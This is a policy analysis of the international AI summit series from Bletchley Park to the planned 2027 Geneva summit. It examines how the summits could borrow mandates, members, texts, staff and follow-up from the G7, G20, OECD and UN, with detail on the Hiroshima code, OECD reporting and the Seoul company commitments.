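# How international AI safety summits can use the G7, the G20 and other existing forums

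## What the AI summits are and what they could take from other forums

Since November 2023, governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in Britain, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. A fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Leaders and ministers attend, along with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, and each summit so far has ended in a non-binding declaration. The summit series is not based on a treaty, and it has no fixed membership and no secretariat (permanent staff who prepare meetings, keep records and track promises).

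Older bodies also work on AI. The G7 and the G20 are groups of governments whose leaders meet every year, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations (UN) are treaty organisations with large permanent staffs. All four are forums, meaning standing arrangements in which governments meet regularly, with or without a treaty. The AI summits attract leaders and publicity for a few days at a time, but there is very little in between. The older forums might help fill that gap by lending authority, staff, members or a way of following up on promises.

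### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The United Kingdom convened the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It covered what British officials called "frontier AI", meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the aim as identifying next steps for the safe development of this technology. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part along with the European Union (EU), and all agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable systems, through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed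 to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write national policies in light of it.

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration planned to work through existing forums, not a new institution. The declaration uses the phrase "existing international fora" four times, in passages on cooperation on AI risks in general, action on the risks of frontier AI, a network of safety research, and a continuing global dialogue. On frontier risks, the governments resolved to act through these forums and other initiatives, including later AI Safety Summits, which makes the summits one channel among several. The idea of working through other bodies therefore dates from the first summit, but the declaration did not name any forums or give them tasks.

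The Republic of Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with the United Kingdom as co-host. Leaders of only ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Korea and Singapore) and the EU agreed to the main text, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not join the ministerial statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

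The best-known result of the Seoul summit is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises on managing severe risks that sixteen AI developers signed. The Chinese firm Zhipu.ai signed up, though the Chinese government did not. Each company promises to identify and manage the risks of its models, to hold itself accountable, and to be open about how it does so. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot reduce enough (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The signatories were also to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, according to the British government's closing release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Later signatories brought the total to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

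France hosted the third meeting, renamed the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Participants came from over 100 countries, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), and the agenda had grown along with attendance. The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet deals with access to AI, open models, jobs, market concentration and energy. Its list of priorities, reproduced in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, still includes safety, with "safe" as one of seven adjectives describing the AI that the signatories want.

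The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government complained that the text left global governance unclear and said too little about national security, while US Vice President JD Vance warned against heavy regulation in his Paris speech. China did sign, so the split was nearly the reverse of the one in Seoul. Reports differ on how many signed. ThePrint counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union; Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* lists 61 countries and the same two unions; HCAMag gives a total of 64 signatories. Late signatures are the most likely explanation, since that is what happened a year later.

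India held the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The article gives the number of endorsers as 81 in its headline and 88 in its text, but the official text of the New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists 92: 90 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

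Most of the other published figures were counted while the list was still growing. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, first announced 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total from 88 to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica, Guatemala or Colombia, so Colombia was probably the last to join. The "89 countries and the EU" in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) is consistent with the total of 91 if it leaves out IFAD.

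The United States and the United Kingdom returned as endorsers in New Delhi, and China remained one. Argentina, South Africa and Türkiye, all G20 members, are not among the endorsers, and neither is Nigeria, which, like Türkiye, had signed at Bletchley. Nobody published a list of refusals, so these four countries may have declined or may simply not have got round to endorsing.

The wording probably made this easier. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi text, and the endorsers mostly "take note" of projects or "recognize" them instead of promising to do anything. The words "safety" and "risk" do not occur, although the summits began as a response to AI safety concerns. At Bletchley governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the potential risks of advanced AI, while in New Delhi they agreed that deepening their understanding of "potential security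 aspects remains important". Roughly three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as had endorsed the Bletchley one a little over two years earlier.

### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit at Palexpo in Geneva, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from OFCOM, the Swiss communications office, gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second brings safety back into the programme, though safe use is a broader and softer subject than the safe development of the most capable models, which was the topic at Bletchley. The Swiss also describe the framework as open enough to take in new developments, so the agenda may still change.

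Switzerland is handling the preparations almost entirely by itself. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. The department for environment, transport, energy and communications leads the work, together with the foreign and economic departments. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute but get no say over the agenda or the political outcomes. *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), in the Swiss trade magazine Netzwoche, called the budget rather small but reported that the minister in charge, Albert Rösti, was confident.

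The United Arab Emirates (UAE) also has a role, but its extent is unclear. Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency, says the UAE will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the one after it. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi meets President of Swiss Confederation* refers more cautiously to a Swiss "interest in partnering". In Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), the Swiss president looks forward to collaborating with the UAE as the 2028 host.

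The claim that a UN agency will co-host the 2027 summit is a mistake. It comes from the Indian news agency ANI, whose *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) lists the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, as co-host. ANI was reporting on a speech Rösti gave on 8 July 2026 to open AI for Good, a yearly ITU event on practical uses of AI. Rösti said that Switzerland was "proud to co-host this Summit" with the ITU, meaning AI for Good (official text in *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, Rösti, 2026). Near the end of the speech, he said that Switzerland would host the 2027 summit and mentioned no partner. ANI put the 2027 announcement before the remark about co-hosting, so "this Summit" seemed to mean the one in 2027.

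The organisers given for AI for Good and the Geneva AI Summit also differ. ITU describes AI for Good as its own event, with Switzerland as co-convener. The calendar entry in the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists only two Swiss government departments as organisers of the Geneva AI Summit.

However, AI for Good will run from 21 to 25 June 2027, also at Palexpo, according to the Social Science Research Council's *2027 AI for Good Global Summit*, so its opening days will coincide with the government summit. A timeline in ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) appears to place a "Swiss AI Action Summit" next to the 2027 edition. A month earlier, in May, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance will meet in New York, according to an ITU release in eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). Sharing an organiser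 as well as a venue and a week would bring the staff and governing members of ITU, the UN agency behind AI for Good, into the government summit.

### Four existing forums

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty or secretariat. Each year one member holds the presidency. That member sets the agenda and hosts the leaders' summit, and its officials do most of the staff work. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts beforehand. The resulting promises are political, and no member can enforce them against another.

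The G20 works in much the same way but has a wider membership of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Its members include all the G7 countries as well as China, India, Brazil, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Like the G7, it has no treaty or permanent staff, and its declarations are not binding. The previous, current and next hosts work together as a troika to keep some continuity.

The OECD is a treaty organisation based in Paris, with about forty member countries, most of them wealthy. Its permanent secretariat collects data, drafts standards and organises reviews in which members examine one another's policies. Its 1960 founding convention provides for two main kinds of legal act. Decisions bind the members that vote for them, while recommendations carry only a political expectation that members will follow them. The OECD's AI principles are a recommendation.

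The UN has 193 member states and operates under its 1945 Charter. Its Secretariat serves the General Assembly, where every state has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations, while the Security Council can make binding decisions on peace and security. The UN system also includes specialised agencies with their own treaties, budgets and staff. One of them, the ITU, has 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members.

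### What the summit series lacks

The G7 and the G20, like the AI summits, have no treaty or secretariat, yet both have kept going for decades. But they also have a known list of members and a set order for chairing, which the AI summits lack. This lets officials know years ahead who will be responsible and whom to call.

No published rule covers how to choose a summit host when two countries volunteer, or when none does. For the 2027 summit, the Swiss government put itself forward in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). Swiss officials told MLex, in *Switzerland expresses interest in hosting 2027 global AI summit* (2025), that they were discussing the procedural steps for an official announcement with India, the host of the preceding summit. By January 2026 the funding was in place and the Federal Council was leaving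 the final decision to the summit in New Delhi, where the Swiss president made the announcement on 19 February. The process went smoothly, with one volunteer and a willing predecessor.

The host also chooses the theme, so while the next host is undecided, the agenda is too. The summits don't have a settled name either. The Swiss government calls the 2027 meeting the "Geneva AI Summit", Rösti has called it the "World Summit on AI", the ITU has called it the "Swiss AI Action Summit", and the Abu Dhabi Media Office calls it the "2027 AI Impact Summit in Geneva".

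Membership is just as loose. Each host decides whom to invite, and each government decides at each summit whether to endorse the text. Twenty-eight countries endorsed the main document at Bletchley, ten endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul and 90 endorsed the one in New Delhi. One advantage is that the United States and the United Kingdom could stay out of the Paris statement and return a year later, because they had no formal membership to give up. But a promise made by one set of governments does not obviously bind the next set.

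The lack of a secretariat causes small problems, such as the contradictory counts for Paris and New Delhi, and larger ones. In Seoul ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* reported, and the British government expected proposals in time for discussion before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. By then the chair, the theme and the list of signatories had all changed, and nobody was responsible for following up on the plan. Company commitments also lack follow-up. Anyone can see whether a firm has published a safety framework, but nobody at the summits is responsible for judging whether the framework is good or whether the firm keeps to it. In New Delhi governments took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a Global AI Impact Commons, a Trusted AI Commons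 and an international network of AI for Science institutions, but the declaration does not assign any of these to a permanent body.

The summits have developed some continuity by habit. The United Kingdom, as the previous host, helped to run Seoul. India co-chaired Paris a year before its own summit, and the UAE may do the same in Geneva. This is close to a troika, but it is informal and depends on each host's goodwill. The Paris signatories kept to an earlier practice of covering only civil uses of AI. An expert group has continued the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley, from one summit to the next, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The report and the institutes have staff and budgets outside the summits, which is probably a large part of why they have lasted.

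### Six things a summit can borrow

"Linking the summits to the G7" or "working with the UN" can mean very different arrangements, some trivial and some demanding. This section therefore distinguishes six things a summit might take from another forum.

1. A mandate, meaning the subjects and tasks that governments have authorised a forum to take on. If a forum already has a mandate for AI, a summit can send work there without a new negotiation over whether it belongs. If the mandate covers only economic policy or only civil uses, the summit is stuck with that limit as well.

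2. Members. A summit can invite everyone who belongs to an existing group, which spares the host a quarrel over the guest list. It also takes over that group's gaps: a summit built on the G7 leaves out China and India.

3. A place in the calendar. Leaders or officials who are meeting anyway can stay a day longer, as delegates in Geneva will be able to do for AI for Good. This is the cheapest thing to borrow, and by itself it creates no duties for either side.

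4. Ready-made texts. In the copy of the Seoul Declaration from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders refer to an international code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, which the G7 had written the year before. They did not have to draft one themselves. Governments that had no hand in the original may be less willing to accept such a text.

5. Staff. Officials of a permanent organisation can draft papers, keep the list of signatories and brief the next host. They answer to their own members and work within their own budget, so a summit can use them only if those members agree.

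6. Follow-up. Someone has to record what governments and companies promised, ask them later what they did, and publish the answers. The fullest version is a handover, in which a summit assigns its unfinished work to a permanent body and can then stop meeting without losing it.

A summit can take some of these from a forum without the others. Seoul took a text from the G7 but no staff, and Geneva will be close to the ITU but won't have an ITU mandate. The list runs roughly from what hosts have found hardest to neglect to what they have found easiest. Every summit needs a guest list and a date, but follow-up matters only after the host has handed over the chair.

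Governments have tried various combinations of the six, in AI and in other fields. They have addressed AI through the G7, the G20, the UN and the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD later absorbed. Nuclear security, finance and climate have longer records of leaders' meetings alongside permanent bodies. In each case, it matters which of the six things one body supplied to another, which countries were absent at the time, and what still worked after a government with other priorities took over the chair.

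## The G7: a code of conduct that the OECD monitors

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, almost six months before the first AI summit. According to *The Gender Code* (2025), the process had four parts: an analysis of the main risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced systems, and joint projects on tools and good practice. The code matters most for the summits because it covers many of the same companies and subjects as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul. Unlike those commitments, it is supported by a permanent organisation, the OECD, which collects and publishes company reports.

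### From Hiroshima to the OECD

G7 digital ministers issued a statement on 7 September 2023, and the G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and code on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. The process took five months, which is quick for an international text, probably because the text was voluntary and only seven governments and the EU had to agree on it.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists of 11 voluntary actions. Under the code, developers should test their systems internally and have independent outsiders test them too, keep looking for misuse after release, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new system. They should also share information about incidents and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that someone could use to run a copy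 of the model. Other actions cover labelling AI-generated content, safety research, technical standards, and personal data and copyright. The risks that developers should examine include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

In the same text, the G7 governments promised proposals for monitoring tools. These took much longer to develop than the code. Ministers returned to the subject in Trento in March 2024, under Italy's presidency. The G7's digital working group then asked the OECD to work out how to monitor companies' use of the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024). The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that year on 20 organisations from ten countries. G7 governments agreed on the final version in December (Japan's Ministry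 of Internal Affairs and Communications, *News & Updates*). The OECD opened it to companies on 7 February 2025, more than 15 months after the leaders had welcomed the code.

Like the AI summits, the G7 has no secretariat, so it borrowed staff from the OECD. The summits also gave the G7's reporting framework an audience of governments and companies that a G7 meeting would not have attracted. The framework officially launched at the Paris summit (OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*), and a year later the OECD and Japan co-hosted a session on it at the New Delhi summit (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*).

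Countries outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Kishida Fumio, then Japan's prime minister, announced it in May 2024 with more than 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, and a parallel Partners' Community had 38 companies and other organisations (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026)). Joining the group means supporting "the spirit" of the process. Its members exchange information, have met twice in Tokyo, and in 2026 agreed on an action plan that the group describes as voluntary.

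### How a company reports

An organisation that wants to take part answers every question in the OECD's online questionnaire, declares that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and repeats the process within 12 months. The original questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had seven sections covering all 11 actions. Most questions were open-ended, such as how the organisation tests whether a system is ready to leave development, or who can report a fault to the organisation.

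The OECD replaced this form on 28 May 2026, during the French presidency of the G7. Version 2.0 has many more tick-boxes and separates companies that train models from those that build applications on them or use them. It also has new questions on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. A company that runs agents has to state, for instance, whether it limits the tools they can use and whether a person can interrupt them.

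The OECD publishes every report in full under the name of the organisation that filed it. Before publication, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that no question is left blank, and that the links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Organisations that commit to the code and report on it may appear on the OECD's website under a "HAIP Brand". The OECD says the brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

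The OECD can remove an organisation from that listing if it has not reported for over a year, or if its conduct turns out not to match its report. The first condition is easy to check. The second requires comparing the report with what the company does, which the OECD has said it will not do. In practice, removal on that ground would depend on a journalist, a regulator or an employee coming forward.

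By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from the first round in 2025 and 35 from 2026. In each round, one American organisation's name is blank. The unnamed organisation in 2025 was Google, which the OECD (2025) lists among the companies whose reports it analysed, and the one in 2026 is most likely Google too. If so, 44 organisations have reported at least once, and 16 of the 25 first-round participants have reported again.

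Amazon and SoftBank are among the nine that have not, although both had promised a new report. All nine have now gone more than a year without one. The OECD (2026) listed 55 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0 when it came out, and about 20 of them had a report online six months later. The French developer Mistral AI also pledged but is not on the list of reports. Reports may take some time to appear, as the OECD put most of the 2026 ones online on a single day in October. For now, though, a pledge to report is weak evidence that a report will follow.

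Which country holds the G7 presidency seems to affect who takes part. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the presidency, more than from any other country. They include the Paris transport operator RATP and several small software firms. Broader participation was partly the aim, since the OECD (2026) wanted the new version to reach beyond large model developers, especially to small and medium-sized businesses. This breadth makes the framework less useful to a summit concerned with the most capable systems. Only five of the 35 reports from 2026 come from original signatories of the Seoul commitments, counting the unnamed report as Google's.

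### What the reports have shown so far

The main analysis is Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published by the OECD in September 2025. It covers the 20 reports received by then. The large technology companies had more advanced methods than the rest, particularly for risks to society as a whole, while smaller organisations concentrated on problems in their own sector. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few apart from some large firms had technical ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks.

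Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses tended to put the information into contracts, which outsiders can't read. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the same analysis, adds that several participants found the exercise useful because it clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

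All of this is self-reported, and the organisations that volunteered are probably more careful than those that did not. Even if accurate, the reports are hard to compare, because the definition of advanced AI was loose enough for both leading developers and small teams to take part. The participants also objected strongly to any ranking, arguing that it would punish honest companies and discourage others from joining. That is a reasonable worry about a voluntary scheme, but without verification or ranking, a company faces few consequences for a poor report.

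*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified. The researchers examined public documents, collected in early 2026, from 200 of the world's largest companies to see which of 24 kinds of AI risk each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The sample includes only publicly listed companies, so it leaves out some leading developers.

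Companies that choose their own topics may therefore pass over the severe risks that prompted the Bletchley summit. Saeri and colleagues recommend asking each company which risks it faces and what it does about each one. Version 2.0 has a compulsory question on how a company classifies risks, but a company can answer it without saying which risks apply to its own products.

The same study includes a more hopeful comparison with company reporting on climate, which also began as voluntary and inconsistent. Researchers collected the reports, a task force proposed a common format in 2017, and regulators later built on it. When the United Kingdom made emissions reporting compulsory for listed companies, their emissions fell by about 8% relative to those of similar European firms. The Hiroshima reports could develop in a similar way, but the fall in emissions followed a legal requirement, and no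 G7 government has proposed one for these reports.

### Two sets of promises from the same companies

Six of the 16 companies that originally signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have also filed a Hiroshima report: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other ten are G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Inflection publicly supported the code when it came out, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, but has not filed a report. IBM, Meta and xAI are American, so being based outside the G7 does not explain why they have not filed.

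The two texts compare as follows, using AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments.

| Subject | Hiroshima code (2023) | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The most advanced AI systems, including generative AI | General-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models |
| Risks covered | A named list, from weapons and hacking to bias and disinformation | Severe risks, which each company specifies |
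| Testing | Internal and independent external tests, especially before release | Assessment before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| Limits on risk | No thresholds | Each company sets thresholds above which a risk is intolerable |
| Risks that remain too high | Developers should not build or release systems in ways that pose substantial risks | Companies will not build or release a system if they cannot keep its risks below the threshold |
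| Security | Protection of model weights, including against insiders | The same |
| Publication | Reports on significant new systems, plus risk policies | A safety framework and a public account of how the company carries it out |
| Personal data and copyright | Safeguards for both | Not covered |
| Follow-up | Yearly report to the OECD, unverified | None at the summits |

The overlap is greatest in the Seoul preamble, where the companies affirm eight current best practices that each correspond to one of the G7's actions: outside testing, information sharing, security, rewards for people who find faults, marking of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on the world's greatest challenges. Some of the wording is nearly identical, and in both texts the public reports are to cover "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".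 The G7's actions on internal governance and technical standards have rough equivalents later in the Seoul text, so only the action on data and copyright has none.

The Seoul leaders' declaration mentions the G7's Hiroshima code, but the commitments that companies made at Seoul do not. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, a paper from December 2024, observed that the Seoul signatories had not explicitly endorsed the code. A company that has since adopted both has made many of the same promises twice, to overlapping groups of governments, and only the G7 has a body, the OECD, to collect the results.

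Under the G7 code, a developer should avoid "substantial risks" but does not have to say in advance how much risk would be too much. Under the Seoul commitments, a signatory has to set that level, explain how it chose it, and describe what it will do if a model reaches it. This is an important addition because it lets outsiders hold the company to its own standard, at least in principle.

The OECD has already brought the two closer together. Its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes a new question about the thresholds at which an organisation considers severe risks unreasonable, and a note to that question cites the Seoul commitments by name. Two other questions draw on the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are company promises from the 2026 summit. One is about statistics on how people use AI, and the other is about testing models in languages that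 developers tend to neglect. The same yearly report can therefore cover company promises from the G7, Seoul and New Delhi.

A report to the OECD would cover the eight shared practices well, along with internal governance and security. It would be less adequate on thresholds, because an organisation without any may describe its general decision-making instead. That is sensible for a small firm that uses somebody else's model, but a Seoul signatory that gave the same answer would have broken its commitment, and the OECD would still publish its report. A single report could serve both purposes if the Seoul companies attached their safety frameworks and stated their actual thresholds when answering that question, though the summits would still need somebody to read the answers.

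### Kananaskis and Evian

The G7 leaders' own interest in AI has shifted since 2023. At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, they issued separate statements on selected themes instead of the usual single communiqué. One statement, on AI for prosperity, came with a roadmap for adopting the technology, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by CAIDP, a policy centre in Washington. Meanwhile, the OECD kept collecting Hiroshima reports. It had the G7's request, the questionnaire and the staff, so the work did not depend on Canada's priorities for the year.

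France also issued themed texts instead of a communiqué at the Evian summit, held from 15 to 17 June 2026. There were nine, all agreed unanimously, according to Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. This format helps a divided group because a dispute over one subject need not prevent agreement on the others. None of the nine is specifically about AI, although one concerns the safety of children online.

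One paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) discusses frontier models. In it, the leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practices, and they encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to existing G7 groups. These tasks are modest, but each goes to officials who already meet, which was not true of most projects in the New Delhi declaration. The statement does not mention the Hiroshima code.

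The leaders also held a session on digital technology and AI with about a dozen heads of technology companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI (Euronews, 2026). The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, saw a shift in power because the executives joined the official discussions rather than a side event. Their presence is useful for a voluntary code because the executives can decide whether their companies will comply. It also gives the companies a chance to influence the rules before other governments have seen them.

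techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders at Evian also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give countries other than the United States access to advanced American models. The growth statement does not include the scheme. At his closing press conference, Macron described a broader platform on which a number of democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security. He said that the leaders had agreed on this and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. The growth statement does not mention the platform either, so the evidence for that agreement is the host's own account.

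### A small group and its guests

The G7's small size helps it act quickly, and it produced a detailed code in five months. Follow-up was slower, with a long wait for the questionnaire. Of the 16 original Seoul signatories, 11 have their headquarters in a G7 country: nine in the United States, one in Canada and one in France. If G7 governments agree on what to ask of developers, they can reach most of the leading Western companies directly.

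The usual objection to using the G7 is that neither China nor India is a member. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a guest article from civil society published by the OECD, argued before the Paris summit that a host should be neutral enough to attract all the major AI powers, including the United States and China, because otherwise the dialogue could not be truly global. China signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but it would have no say in any unfinished work that a summit handed to the G7.

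Supporters of the G7 can reply that it has become much less exclusive, although guests and Friends Group members still have less influence than G7 members. India was on the Friends Group's membership list in May 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the Indian company Infosys has reported to the OECD twice. India was also a guest at Evian, along with Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea. But the Friends Group supports a code that the G7 had already written, and the Evian growth statement names only Egypt, Kenya and South Korea as supporters, not India or Brazil, the two largest economies among the guests.

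The reply works fairly well for India but hardly at all for China, which was not on the Friends Group's list. Macron wants his platform partly to keep frontier models out of the hands of "authoritarian regimes", so China seems unlikely to be invited to join. The G7 can still talk to China. Six days before the Evian summit closed, France held a videoconference on economic imbalances with G7 members, partner countries and China. Macron called it the first of its kind in over 20 years and expected the discussion to continue in the G20, where China is a member.

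## The G20: wider membership and an agenda that changes with each presidency

The G20 includes China and India, the two countries whose absence most weakens the G7. Its members represent two-thirds of the world's population and 85% of its economic output, according to Radu's *The G20 and Global AI Governance* (2024). Its leaders first discussed AI in 2018, five years before the Bletchley summit. But each presidency sets its own agenda, and the focus of the G20's AI work has moved from general principles to small businesses, then to African development and, in 2026, to rapid adoption with little new regulation.

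Sixteen of the G20's 21 members were among the 29 participants at Bletchley Park, all except Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and the African Union. If Britain had invited only G20 members, it would have added those five and left out 13 of the countries that came. Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain would still have been represented through the EU, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda through the African Union, but Chile, Israel, the Philippines, Singapore, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UAE would not have been represented. Switzerland and the UAE are due to host the next two AI summits, so limiting those summits to G20 members would exclude the hosts.

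### From Osaka to Johannesburg

The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) records that G20 leaders promised at their 2018 summit in Buenos Aires to continue working on AI. Japan, which held the presidency in 2019, gave the group a text to work from. The OECD adopted its recommendation on AI on 22 May 2019. G20 ministers drew on it for the G20 AI Principles, which they adopted on 9 June, and the leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka at the end of the month.

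The principles are non-binding and have two parts. The first lists five aims for anyone who develops or runs AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The second suggests steps for governments, such as investing in research, adapting their rules, preparing workers and cooperating internationally.

The G20, which has no staff of its own, could act so quickly because the OECD had already drafted the text. In return, the OECD's ideas gained the support of China, India, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia, none of which is an OECD member.

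The next presidencies built on the principles. In 2020, Saudi Arabia's presidency collected examples of national policies that put them into practice and held a dialogue on AI in the pandemic response. In 2021, Italy's presidency added the needs of small firms and start-ups and, according to the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, connected AI to labour rights. Raina and Batra's (2024) history of the subject, in the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, covers the Rome and New Delhi summits but includes nothing from Indonesia's presidency in 2022.

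India's presidency widened the G20's discussion of AI. In September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, the leaders in New Delhi listed many issues that governments would have to address, including human oversight, bias, safety and data protection. They favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that also took account of risks. They promised to cooperate internationally and hold further discussions on the international governance of AI, but did not choose a forum for them.

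Radu sorted 28 AI governance initiatives by how firm they were. Binding laws and treaties were the firmest, followed by permanent arrangements, such as expert bodies with paid staff, and then non-binding texts. Among the non-binding texts, Radu classed the New Delhi declaration and the Bletchley Declaration as statements of position, and the G7's Hiroshima Process as practical guidance. By this measure, joining the AI summits to the G20 would combine two sources of declarations without giving either an institution.

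Brazil's 2024 presidency concentrated on AI for sustainable development and for reducing inequality. South Africa continued in that direction in 2025 and set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The G20 published the task force's results, *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), as a chair's statement, which does not need every member's agreement. The task force's main new project was an AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform to improve African countries' access to computing power, training, data and infrastructure. The task force also dealt with deepfakes, datasets in local and indigenous languages, and a new UNESCO facility to help governments write AI policy.

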